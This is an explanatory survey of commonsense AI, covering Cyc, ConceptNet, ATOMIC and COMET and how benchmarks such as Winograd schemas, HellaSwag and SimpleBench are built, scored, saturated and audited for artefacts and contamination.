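Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, estimates that it cost $200 million in total and produced about 30 million rules, and concludes that it failed. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever reached general intelligence and argues that Cycorp's secrecy made the failure worse. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a passage recalling Lenat's original prediction that Cyc would learn by reading and conduct scientific experiments on its own once people had entered enough knowledge by hand. Lenat repeatedly said this breakthrough was close, but it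 never came. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos had already called the project a "catastrophic failure" in 2015.

Cyc's defenders point to its influence and its customers. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, credits it in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* with many new ideas, including ways to represent context and organise hierarchies. The article lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked for Cyc's help. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes the clinic's project, which was meant to find patients for clinical studies and explain each selection. The project also needed new entries in the knowledge base and a new interface for doctors, so it is weak evidence that Cyc's general common sense was useful.

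Outside researchers had little chance to settle the matter. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) compared several collections of commonsense knowledge but left out Cyc, because Cycorp had discontinued its research licence and a commercial one cost over $1 million. A free extract, OpenCyc, consisted mainly of statements about which categories belong to which, and Cycorp withdrew it in 2017. The critics are right about Lenat's prediction, because in 2023 he was still describing a system whose staff checked every assertion by hand. It is harder to say how Cyc's common sense would have compared with that of other systems.

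### Open Mind Common Sense and ConceptNet

Through Open Mind Common Sense, which Push Singh described in 2002, members of the public contributed the most basic things a person knows. ConceptNet began as a graph that a program parsed from these contributions. As Speer, Chin and Havasi explain in *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016), each entry connects two words or phrases by a labelled relation, as in (dog, HasA, tail). Contributors therefore did not need to know any logic. There are 36 relations, including PartOf, UsedFor and Causes, and each entry has a weight.

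The 2016 version of ConceptNet had over 21 million entries about more than 8 million words and phrases, but 18.1 million came from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Many of the entries about what things are for and what they are part of came from volunteers and from players of online games designed to collect such facts. Hwang and colleagues counted 3.4 million English entries in a later version and found that 90% concerned categories or word meanings, such as synonyms, leaving about 340,000 for everything else. The commonsense entries were of good quality, with paid judges accepting 88.6% of a sample as always, often or sometimes true.

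Speer and colleagues used the graph to improve word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a word based on the words that appear near it in text. Their method moves the vectors of connected words closer together. The combined system correctly answered 56.1% of a set of analogy questions from American college entrance tests, which equalled the best earlier result and was slightly below the average human score. ConceptNet was therefore a useful supplement to learning from text, a more modest role than Lenat had planned for Cyc.

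Instead of relying on volunteers, TransOMCS used a program to extract entries from sentences in Wikipedia, Yelp and Reddit. This produced 18.48 million entries in ConceptNet's format, but Hwang and colleagues' judges accepted only 41.7% of a sample of them.

### ATOMIC and COMET

In *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) also doubted that text would supply what people leave unsaid, so they paid people to write it. They gathered 24,313 short descriptions of events, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", from stories, books and other sources. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then answered questions in their own words about what PersonX intended, what had to happen first, what PersonX would want to do next and how others would feel. The answers fall under nine relations. For the compliment, workers wrote that PersonX wanted to be nice and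 that PersonY would feel flattered and want to return the compliment. The collection has 877,108 statements, and other workers judged 86.2% of a sample valid.

Hwang and colleagues expanded ATOMIC to 1.33 million statements and 23 relations, adding the uses of objects and the things that can prevent an event. Judges accepted 91.3% of a sample of the statements. But when the researchers compared the original ATOMIC with the commonsense part of ConceptNet, they found a match for only 0.1% of ATOMIC's statements. The small overlap is unsurprising, since ATOMIC is mostly about social life and ConceptNet is mostly about objects, but it means that each collection had left out almost everything in the other. Hwang and colleagues concluded that people would never write enough statements by hand to cover every situation.

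Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) built COMET to fill such gaps by further training GPT, an early OpenAI language model, on statements from ATOMIC or ConceptNet. Given the first two parts of a statement, such as "take a nap" and "causes", the model had to produce the third, "have energy". Judges accepted 91.7% of its best answers in ConceptNet's format and 77.5% in ATOMIC's, compared with about 86% of the ATOMIC statements people had written. When the model gave ten answers to each ATOMIC question, the share accepted fell to about 56%, partly because "none" was sometimes the only right answer.

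Some of what COMET produced came from GPT's earlier training on ordinary text. COMET's ConceptNet training data had only one statement about mangoes, that people use them for salsa, but COMET answered that a mango is a fruit. A version without the earlier training answered that a mango is a spice. COMET also made mistakes no person would make, such as giving "your finger" as the place to find a finger.

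West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, then had a language model write the collection itself. They showed GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, some examples from ATOMIC, and it wrote 165,000 new events and several million inferences about them. People judged 10,000 of the results, and the researchers used most of these verdicts to train a second model, which they called a critic, to filter out bad statements. They compared the results with human-written statements for the same seven relations:

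| Collection | Statements | Accepted by judges |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| Written by GPT-3, lightly filtered | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| Written by GPT-3, strictly filtered | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

West and colleagues estimated that a human-written statement cost about six cents and one from GPT-3 about a tenth of a cent. Liu's totals for Cyc come to nearly seven dollars per rule. That figure includes the cost of the reasoning programs, though, and a CycL rule can express far more than a short phrase about PersonX. The judges rated each statement on its own, so a high acceptance rate does not show that a program could combine them into a sound chain of reasoning.

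### A dropped glass in three forms

Suppose we want to record that a drinking glass usually breaks if it falls on a hard floor. These simplified entries show how the fact, or the part of it that fits, might look in each form:

- **CycL:** `(implies (and (isa ?g DrinkingGlass) (fallsOnto ?g ?s) (isa ?s HardSurface)) (breaks ?g))`
- **ConceptNet:** `(glass, HasProperty, fragile)` and `(drop glass, Causes, break)`
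- **ATOMIC:** `PersonX drops PersonY's glass → PersonX wants to apologise`

In the CycL rule, the variable ?g stands for the same object throughout, so a program can conclude that the particular glass Anna dropped is broken. With other rules, it could also infer that there are sharp pieces on the floor and that bare feet are in danger, and it could list every step. But it can conclude nothing about Ben's annoyance until somebody writes rules about that, and it will treat a plastic glass as an exception only if somebody has entered that exception.

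A program can use the ConceptNet entries to follow connections from word to word. For example, if a tumbler is a kind of glass and glass is fragile, it can infer that tumblers are probably fragile. But the entries have no variable for Ben's glass and cannot state the condition that the floor is hard, so the program cannot distinguish a fall on tiles from a fall on a thick carpet. The entries also usually don't specify which sense of a word applies. Windows consist of glass, and people use a glass for drinking, so a program that doesn't separate the two senses might infer that people drink from windows.

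Unlike the other two, the ATOMIC entry lets a program predict that Anna will want to apologise, and similar entries could record that she feels guilty and that Ben is annoyed. The broken glass itself hardly appears, because the original nine relations are all about people. COMET could extend the entry to a vase or a borrowed phone without anyone adding a statement, but it gives no rule or source for its answers, so a user who doubts one has to check it another way.

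### Do language models make written collections unnecessary?

Hwang and colleagues disputed the view, held by some researchers by 2020, that language models already contained commonsense knowledge and made structured collections unnecessary. When they gave GPT-3 a few examples and asked it to complete ATOMIC statements, judges accepted 73.0% of its answers. The judges accepted 84.5% of answers from a version of COMET with about 430 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. COMET's widest lead was over GPT-2 XL, an older model without COMET's extra training, on statements about what could prevent an event. Judges found 85% of COMET's answers plausible, compared with only 1.3% of GPT-2 XL's.

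These results support the written collections less than they seem to. The test covered events and objects that did not appear in COMET's additional training data, so the model had to draw largely on what it had learned from ordinary text. Hwang and colleagues acknowledged that the model may have learned from the collection how to express knowledge it already had. If so, a language model needs good examples more than a complete store of facts. West and colleagues' results also suggest this, since GPT-3 needed only a few examples and a filter to produce a larger and more accurate collection than people had written. But they tested only statements about causes and effects in people's lives, and left physical and temporal knowledge for later work. All these comparisons used models from 2021 or earlier, so they cannot show whether a written collection would still help the models of 2026.

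Lenat and Marcus defend explicit knowledge as a way to make AI more trustworthy. They report that ChatGPT told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Some facts are also too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. Cyc could check a language model's answers, supply the reasoning behind them, or generate millions of obvious statements for its training. The language model could help translate English into CycL. Cycorp's staff tried this by giving GPT-3 a sentence about someone touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The resulting formula looked impressive at first, but it represented the date, rather than the person, as touching the object.

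The essay proposes these combinations without testing whether they beat a language model alone, and Lenat had an obvious interest in Cyc's future. *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) had already described a smaller hybrid, which reasons with logical rules and queries COMET for missing facts, such as the fact that someone has to pour coffee before drinking it. The language model supplies the knowledge and the logic organises it, which reverses the roles that Lenat and Marcus mostly had in mind.

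Others have favored explicit knowledge, but not necessarily Cyc. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, "wholeheartedly" agrees that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world, but treats how to encode it as a separate question. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) recommends curated graphs such as ConceptNet for looking up related concepts, because language models do not give the same answer every time. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees with Lenat and Marcus that language models are unreliable, but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex. It says Cyc's lukewarm reception outside Cycorp is partly due to the system being closed.

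Using a written collection to check a language model brings back the problem of coverage. A program can reject a false statement about cats only if its collection contains or implies something that contradicts the statement. If the collection has nothing relevant, the program cannot distinguish a mistake from a true statement that nobody entered. A language model can produce sentences about almost anything, but Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often "not deep and broad enough".

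## How do commonsense benchmarks work, and how have machines scored?

Since about 2012, researchers have tested whether programs can use everyday knowledge mostly by giving them multiple-choice questions, which many different programs can attempt and a computer can mark in seconds. The egg-cracking task was a poor test for comparing many programs, because each solution was a long list of axioms that only an expert could assess.

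### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thought that test rewarded deception, since a program can dodge a question or make a joke. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed questions about pronouns instead. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or phrase, as in their best-known example:

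- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The program has to work out what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People answer immediately because they know that an object fits into a container only if it is smaller than the space inside. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who in 1972 published a similar pair of sentences in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence in one version and advocate it in the other.

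Changing one word was meant to defeat shortcuts. The two sentences have the same grammar and the same nouns in the same order. A program that always chooses the subject, the nearest noun or the noun more common in text will give the same answer for both, so it will get exactly half of the questions right.

A program might still do better by counting how often each noun appears near the changed word, so the designers excluded pairs in which that word alone reveals the answer. In a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, the answer follows from the fact that pills cannot be pregnant. In one about a race car that passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, "fast" is already associated with race cars. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so word counts should not help. The designers called pairs like this "Google-proof", but they used their own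 judgement to decide which pairs qualified. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) later examined 273 of the sentences and classified 37 as solvable by word association.

Programs did badly at first. The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for one that matched human performance, and several teams competed in New York in 2016. The best entry answered 58% of the first-round questions correctly, while guessing would have scored about 45%. No team qualified for the second round.

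Language models then overtook these programs with a much simpler method. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used language models to calculate which sentence was more probable. For example, the models compared "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" with the same sentence ending in "the suitcase is too big". Several models combined scored 63.7% on the 273 sentences. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7% in early 2019. Later that year RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, scored 90.1% after further training on a much larger set of similar sentences. People had scored about 92% in an earlier study.

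Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) declared the challenge beaten in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Davis and his co-author Morgenstern were two of the three people who had proposed the test. They had expected that a program would need everyday knowledge and reasoning to pass, but they now doubted that passing was good evidence of either, and they did not conclude that machines had common sense.

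### Five larger sets

Experts had written the original sentences one by one, and there were too few to train a model on. From 2018, researchers paid online workers to write thousands of questions. Such questions often contain artefacts, accidental features that let a program find the answer without the ability being tested. For example, if hurried workers often put the word "never" in their wrong answers, a program can learn to reject answers containing "never" without reading the question. The designers of the five best-known sets tried to prevent this in different ways.

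For *CommonsenseQA* (2018), Talmor, Herzig and colleagues used ConceptNet, the graph of everyday concepts. They took a concept such as "river" and three others that ConceptNet links to it by the same relation, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each of the three, a worker wrote a question that it answered and the other two did not, then added two more wrong options. One question asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is "waterfall", and the added options are "pebble" and "mountain". Because all three original concepts have the same link to "river", a program cannot find the answer by looking up what goes with rivers.

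*Social IQa* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) started from events in ATOMIC, which workers turned into short situations with questions about motives, feelings and consequences. In one, Alex has spilled freshly made food all over the floor, and the question is whether Alex will next want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. For many questions, the designers took a wrong option from the correct answers to a different question about the same event. "Cook dinner", for instance, could answer what Alex did beforehand, but not what Alex will do next. Such an option sounds as natural as the right one because its writer meant it as a correct answer.

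Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) built *PIQA*, short for Physical IQA, around practical goals like those on a do-it-yourself instructions website. Workers wrote a goal, a method that achieves it and a similar method that fails. One goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. The correct method is to squeeze the bottle, hold it against the yolk and let go, so that suction lifts the yolk. The wrong method is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. The two descriptions share most of their words, and choosing between them requires knowing that a squeezed bottle sucks in air when released.

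*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) is a large collection of sentence pairs like Winograd's, with a blank in place of the pronoun. In one pair, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, but it becomes Samuel if "less" changes to "more".

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a machine can choose the most plausible continuation of a video caption or how-to article. In one caption, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. In the right continuation, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one of the wrong ones, she gets into a bathtub with the dog. People wrote the right endings, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

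The scores at launch were as follows:

| Set | Questions | Options | Guessing | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 12,247 | 5 | 20% | 88.9% | 55.9% |
| Social IQa | about 38,000 | 3 | 33% | 84.4% | 64.5% |
| Physical IQA | about 21,000 | 2 | 50% | 95% | 77% |
| WinoGrande | about 44,000 | 2 | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% |
| HellaSwag | about 70,000 | 4 | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% |

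BERT, a language model from Google, was the best model on three of the sets, and RoBERTa was the best on Physical IQA and WinoGrande. In every case, the researchers had first trained the model further on thousands of questions from the set it was tested on.

The percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing yields a higher score when there are fewer options. The 77% on Physical IQA covers 54% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and the 64.5% on Social IQa covers 47%, so the gap between them is smaller than in the raw scores.

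### Adversarial filtering

HellaSwag's designers had already seen one of their benchmarks fail. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) had the same format, and its best model at launch scored below 60%, compared with 88% for people. BERT reached 86% about two months later. When the researchers showed BERT only the endings, it still chose correctly about three-quarters of the time. It had learned to recognise the style of the machine-written endings, which required no understanding of the situation.

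Both sets were made with adversarial filtering, in which researchers use one model to find and replace the wrong answers that a machine can easily detect. HellaSwag repeated the procedure with stronger models:

1. The researchers collect real beginnings with their real endings.
2. A language model, in this case OpenAI's first GPT, writes a large pool of alternative endings for each beginning.
3. The researchers combine each real ending with a few from the pool to make a question.
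4. They split the questions at random into two parts. On one part they train a second model, the discriminator, to tell real endings from machine-written ones. HellaSwag used BERT for this.
5. They run the discriminator on the other part. Wherever it easily recognises a machine-written ending, they replace that ending with one from the pool that it finds more convincing.
6. They split the questions again, train a new discriminator and repeat the process until its accuracy stops falling.
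7. People rate the endings, and the researchers keep the questions on which the raters agree most.

Suppose the discriminator gives a question's three false endings probabilities of 2%, 5% and 40% of being real. The first two are too easy to reject, so the researchers might replace them with endings it scores at 30% and 35%. The random splits ensure that the discriminator always scores questions it has not trained on. It can therefore reject an ending only by using patterns that occur across the whole set, which are the patterns the researchers want to remove.

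WinoGrande used AFLite, a version that takes less computation and deletes questions instead of rewriting them. RoBERTa converts each question into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of the questions, then predict the answers to the rest from these numbers alone. If most of them get a question right, it probably contains an artefact, and AFLite removes it. About 12,000 questions remained, and the designers took all the test questions from these. Because AFLite considers each question separately, it removed some questions but kept their twins, which then lacked the protection that pairing was supposed to provide.

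Filtering also affects what a low launch score means. HellaSwag used endings selected because they fooled BERT, and BERT then scored 47.3%. That score partly reflects how well the filter worked, so it is not a neutral estimate of how much common sense language models had in 2019. RoBERTa, which has much the same design as BERT but had more training, reached about 85% within a few months. Filtering can also favour questions that are hard for bad reasons, such as an unclear beginning or a wrong answer as sensible as the right one. The human raters should catch these, but a later audit found many faulty questions in HellaSwag.

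### Scoring by likelihood

A language model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so an evaluator can calculate how probable each option is as a continuation of the question. Trinh and Le's method for pronouns was an early use of this.

Let x be the question and y an option consisting of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Evaluators add logarithms instead of multiplying very small numbers. This gives the total log-likelihood:

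total(y) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so a score closer to zero means a more probable option. Each additional token makes the total more negative, which puts long options at a disadvantage. The length-normalised score corrects for this by taking the average per token:

mean(y) = total(y) / n

Some phrases are also common whatever the question is. The calibrated score subtracts the log-likelihood that the option has after a neutral prompt x₀, such as the single word "Answer:":

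calibrated(y) = total(y) − log P(y | x₀)

This measures how much the question raises the option's probability. Suppose option A has four tokens and a total log-likelihood of −12 after the question, and option B has six tokens and a total of −15. After the neutral prompt, their log-likelihoods are −13 and −18.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −12 | −15 | A |
| Mean | −12 / 4 = −3 | −15 / 6 = −2.5 | B |
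| Calibrated | −12 + 13 = 1 | −15 + 18 = 3 | B |

The model and its probabilities are the same in all three rows. If A is the correct answer, the model earns the point only under the first rule. With different neutral values, such as −15 for A and −16 for B, the calibrated scores would be 3 and 1, and A would win again.

None of the rules is right for every question. The mean can favour a long option with a predictable ending. For example, "of America" is so easy to predict after "the United States" that adding it improves the average. The number of tokens also depends on how each model splits words, so some evaluators divide by the number of characters or bytes instead. Calibration depends on the choice of neutral prompt.

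Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, identified another difficulty: different wordings of the same answer share its probability. A model may correctly predict that Ben needs something to sweep with but put most of the probability on "broom". If the test offers "sweeping brush" instead, that option can lose to a worse answer. The calibrated score reduces this problem, because "sweeping brush" is also improbable after a neutral prompt.

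Evaluators sometimes choose the rule by its results. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the mean for most multiple-choice tests but used calibration for three, because it had raised scores on a separate set of development questions. This is a defensible way to get the best out of a model, but two published scores on the same benchmark may differ partly because evaluators used different rules.

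### Letters, free answers and judges

Evaluators can avoid the problem of length by showing the model all the options and asking for a letter. The model can then compare the options directly, which it cannot do when they are shown one at a time. But the order of the options may influence the result. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that models tended to prefer certain letters regardless of the content.

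Most tests of recent models let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. This also works for commercial models whose developers do not reveal the probabilities of every option. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, describes how it marks the results on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A program searches the text for the chosen letter in multiple-choice questions, and a second language model checks whether answers to other questions are equivalent to the reference answer.

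An open question is harder because the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list. Asked what Ben should do about the broken glass, it might recommend a vacuum cleaner. Another language model often judges the answer against a list of criteria. Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, a test of tutoring rather than common sense, compared such a judge with human raters on 250 examples. The judge agreed with people at a rate of 0.78, while people agreed with one another at 0.75. This is good evidence that the judge can replace an average rater on that test, but it does not guarantee that either would notice a practical mistake, such as using a vacuum cleaner on a wet floor.

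Likelihood scoring uses a formula that anyone can check, but the model only has to rank a few options that someone else wrote. Judging free-form answers better reflects how people use these systems, but any mistakes the judge makes affect the score.

### How the five sets became saturated

Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. On most of the five sets, models came close to the human scores within two to four years:

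| Set | People at launch | Later model score | Model and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 88.9% | 89.4% | KEAR, 2021 |
| Social IQa | 84.4% | 83.2% | UNICORN, 2021 |
| Physical IQA | 95% | 90.1% | UNICORN, 2021 |
| WinoGrande | 94.0% | 87.5% | GPT-4, 2023 |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 95.3% | GPT-4, 2023 |

The models in the table worked under different conditions. Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues trained UNICORN on several commonsense sets together. KEAR, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues presented in *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*, combined several models and looked up related entries in ConceptNet and a dictionary. Access to ConceptNet was a considerable advantage because CommonsenseQA's questions came from it. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 was given only ten solved examples for HellaSwag and five for WinoGrande. Its results are therefore more impressive than the same scores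 from a model trained on thousands of practice questions, provided the test questions were not in GPT-4's training text.

A benchmark can become saturated well below 100%. People scored 84.4% on Social IQa, partly because they do not always agree with the answer key. A model that scored 95% would agree with the key more often than people do, but might not understand social situations better. Among the top models, a difference of one or two points may come from faulty questions or the scoring rule.

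*BYOB*, a newsletter article on building one's own tests, describes the usual benchmark cycle as "invent, optimize, saturate, replace". Its first example is GLUE, a general test of language understanding from 2018, on which models outscored non-experts within a year. SWAG lasted only a few months before HellaSwag replaced it.

These scores are too old to describe the models of 2026. Artificial Analysis lists none of the five sets among its current or retired tests. Researchers still use some of them to test smaller models, as Gevers and Daelemans did, because those models' scores still differ enough to compare.

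### SimpleBench

By 2024 there was demand for questions that people still answered better than the best models. Philip, who makes the AI Explained videos, claimed in *Simple Bench*, an early page about his test, that English speakers could score 90% or more while leading models scored less than 50%. He kept the questions private so that they would not end up in training data.

SimpleBench covers space and time, social intelligence, and "linguistic adversarial robustness", meaning trick questions. In one of the few published examples, someone drops four ice cubes into a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second and an unstated number in the third, while an egg cooks in the pan. The question gives an average per minute and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The right answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot pan, but several of the other options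 match plausible calculations from the numbers given.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SimpleBench* that the test has 213 questions with six options each. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with the letter of its answer, and its score is its average accuracy over five runs. The standard prompt tells the model that it is an expert who will "always pick the most realistic answer". This hint helps with the ice-cube question because it directs the model away from pure arithmetic.

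Random guessing on SimpleBench would score about 17%. In late November 2025, the leaderboard listed GPT-4o mini at 10.7%, so it was drawn to wrong options more often than a random guesser would be. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 41.7%, the best result when the leaderboard was new, and by that November Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4%. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5.1 scored 53.2% and the older GPT-5 scored 56.7%. Extra reasoning before the answer helped some models much more than others. It accompanied a rise from 26.3% to 39.6% between two versions of Kimi K2, but made a difference of only 1.5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

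In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on SimpleBench with 81.9%, according to Doroshenko in a newsletter on AI leaderboards. The previous record was 79.6%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The human baseline is 83.7%, so people were still ahead by 1.8 points, or about four questions.

A report of a higher score followed in September. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a company that makes a web browser, reports these results from the leaderboard on 8 September:

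| Participant | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| People | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |

Tabbit marks these figures as unverified because it could not recheck the original, so the evidence that any model has passed the human baseline is second-hand. The highest model score in SimpleBench's own introduction is Claude Fable's 81.9%, which is below the baseline.

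The human baseline is imprecise. It comes from nine people, and Tabbit reports that each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, which makes 225 answers, or about one per question. If we treat the answers as independent, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the true average for similar people could be anywhere from about 79% to 88%. Fable 5's 81.9% and Fable 5.1's 86.6% both fall within that range. The participants were also native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The results support the claim that the best models now perform about as well as this group, but they don't establish that Fable 5 was worse than people or that Fable 5.1 is better.

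In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two newer models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees. This does not contradict the SimpleBench scores, because office work requires much more than common sense. Strong models also continue to make mistakes on other tests made of seemingly easy questions, such as BrainBench.

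## Do high benchmark scores show that a machine has common sense?

A high score is good evidence of common sense only if a system without common sense would be unlikely to score as well. Researchers have tested this on the well-known commonsense benchmarks by looking for ways to score well without common sense, and by checking whether high-scoring models also do well on other tasks. Their results suggest that a high score is weak evidence of general common sense, although it helps to predict performance on a few related tasks.

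### Control experiments

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers should borrow methods from people who study animals and babies. She explains six principles for evaluating AI models, which she published in AI Magazine in 2026. Perhaps the most important, in her view, is to doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and to design control experiments that test other explanations for the same behaviour.

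Her first example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. He could do this even when his trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw slight, unintentional changes in people's expressions.

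One control experiment rarely settles such a question. In 2007, researchers reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill over one that pushes it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced only in the helping scenes, and found that babies chose whichever puppet appeared with the bouncing. The first group disputed this, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks such exchanges are unfortunately rare in AI research.

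### The HellaSwag audit

On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can run a control experiment by hiding the question. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, which they revised in 2026, did this with HellaSwag, the test of choosing the most plausible ending. They first checked the quality of all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received each question with the intended answer marked and looked for a list of possible faults:

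| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Language errors in the question | 30.9% |
| Language errors in the right answer | 24.1% |
| Language errors in at least one wrong answer | 68.6% |
| At least one implausible wrong answer | 85.1% |
| More than one right answer | 8.0% |

People wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the wrong answers contain more errors. One recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl", which a program can reject without knowing anything about cars.

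Two people also checked 100 of the questions. Gemini agreed with them about language errors in the wrong answers 72% and 69% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the 68.6% is about as reliable as one person's judgement. The figure for implausible answers is much less reliable. Gemini agreed with one person on 79% of the questions and with the other on 47%, while the two people agreed with each other on only 40%, apparently because they had different ideas of what counts as implausible.

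The next test did not depend on such judgements. Chizhov and colleagues deleted the question, leaving only the four endings, and asked ten models to choose again. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same. When the researchers replaced the question with "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, about 65% stayed the same. We can work out the accuracy of each model from their results:

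| Model and method | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, by likelihood | 62% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, by likelihood | 84% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 32B, by likelihood | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing a number | 92% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B, choosing a number | 86% | 50% |

Guessing would score 25%. A model that is not given the situation cannot use common sense to work out what happens next, so the endings must contain artefacts that hint at the right answer. All ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without the situations, which suggests that they respond to similar artefacts.

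Some of the clues are easy to identify. Llama answered 65% of questions correctly when the wrong answers contained language errors, but 52% when the right answer did. It also scored 72% when the right answer was the longest and 59% when it was not. HellaSwag's designers filtered its endings against the models of 2019, and an ending that fooled BERT may be easy for a later model to recognize as garbled.

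The 68% figure is easy to misread because it includes choices that were wrong both times, and because a model may reach the same answer in different ways with and without the question. The models clearly use the question when they have it, since it adds 22 points to Qwen's score under likelihood scoring. Some of their success without it may reflect a kind of common sense, because an ending in which somebody eats a bucket is implausible in any story. But HellaSwag is supposed to test whether a model can connect an ending to a situation, and a model can earn a large part of the score without doing that.

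How well a model can score without seeing the question varies between benchmarks. Chizhov and colleagues built BenCheck, a software package that runs tests for this automatically, and applied it to other benchmarks using Google's Gemma 3 12B. On Physical IQA, removing the goal and leaving only the two methods lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 77.1%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. On WinoGrande, removing the sentence lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. WinoGrande's answers are single words, such as names, which leave little room for clues. This makes the benchmark hard to exploit, but Gemma's score on it is not very impressive, because the model did little better than guessing even when it could see the sentence.

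These results do not show that the models lack common sense. A model with excellent common sense would also do well on HellaSwag and notice that four kinds of vinyl make no sense, but a model without it could get many of the same points.

### What contamination would explain

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. Mitchell writes that this seems to happen rather frequently, and Bean and colleagues expect it even when developers act in good faith. Benchmark designers add to the risk by reusing material. In Bean and colleagues' review, 38.2% of the benchmarks took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

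Contamination could explain a high score, and also some of the right answers that models gave without seeing the question, because a model that has memorised the right ending may give it a high probability wherever it appears. A model may recognise the real ending of a HellaSwag question without having seen the benchmark, since about two-thirds of the validation questions come from the how-to website WikiHow and the model may have been trained on the original article. Bean and colleagues therefore advise designers to check whether common training data includes a benchmark's source material, as well as the benchmark itself.

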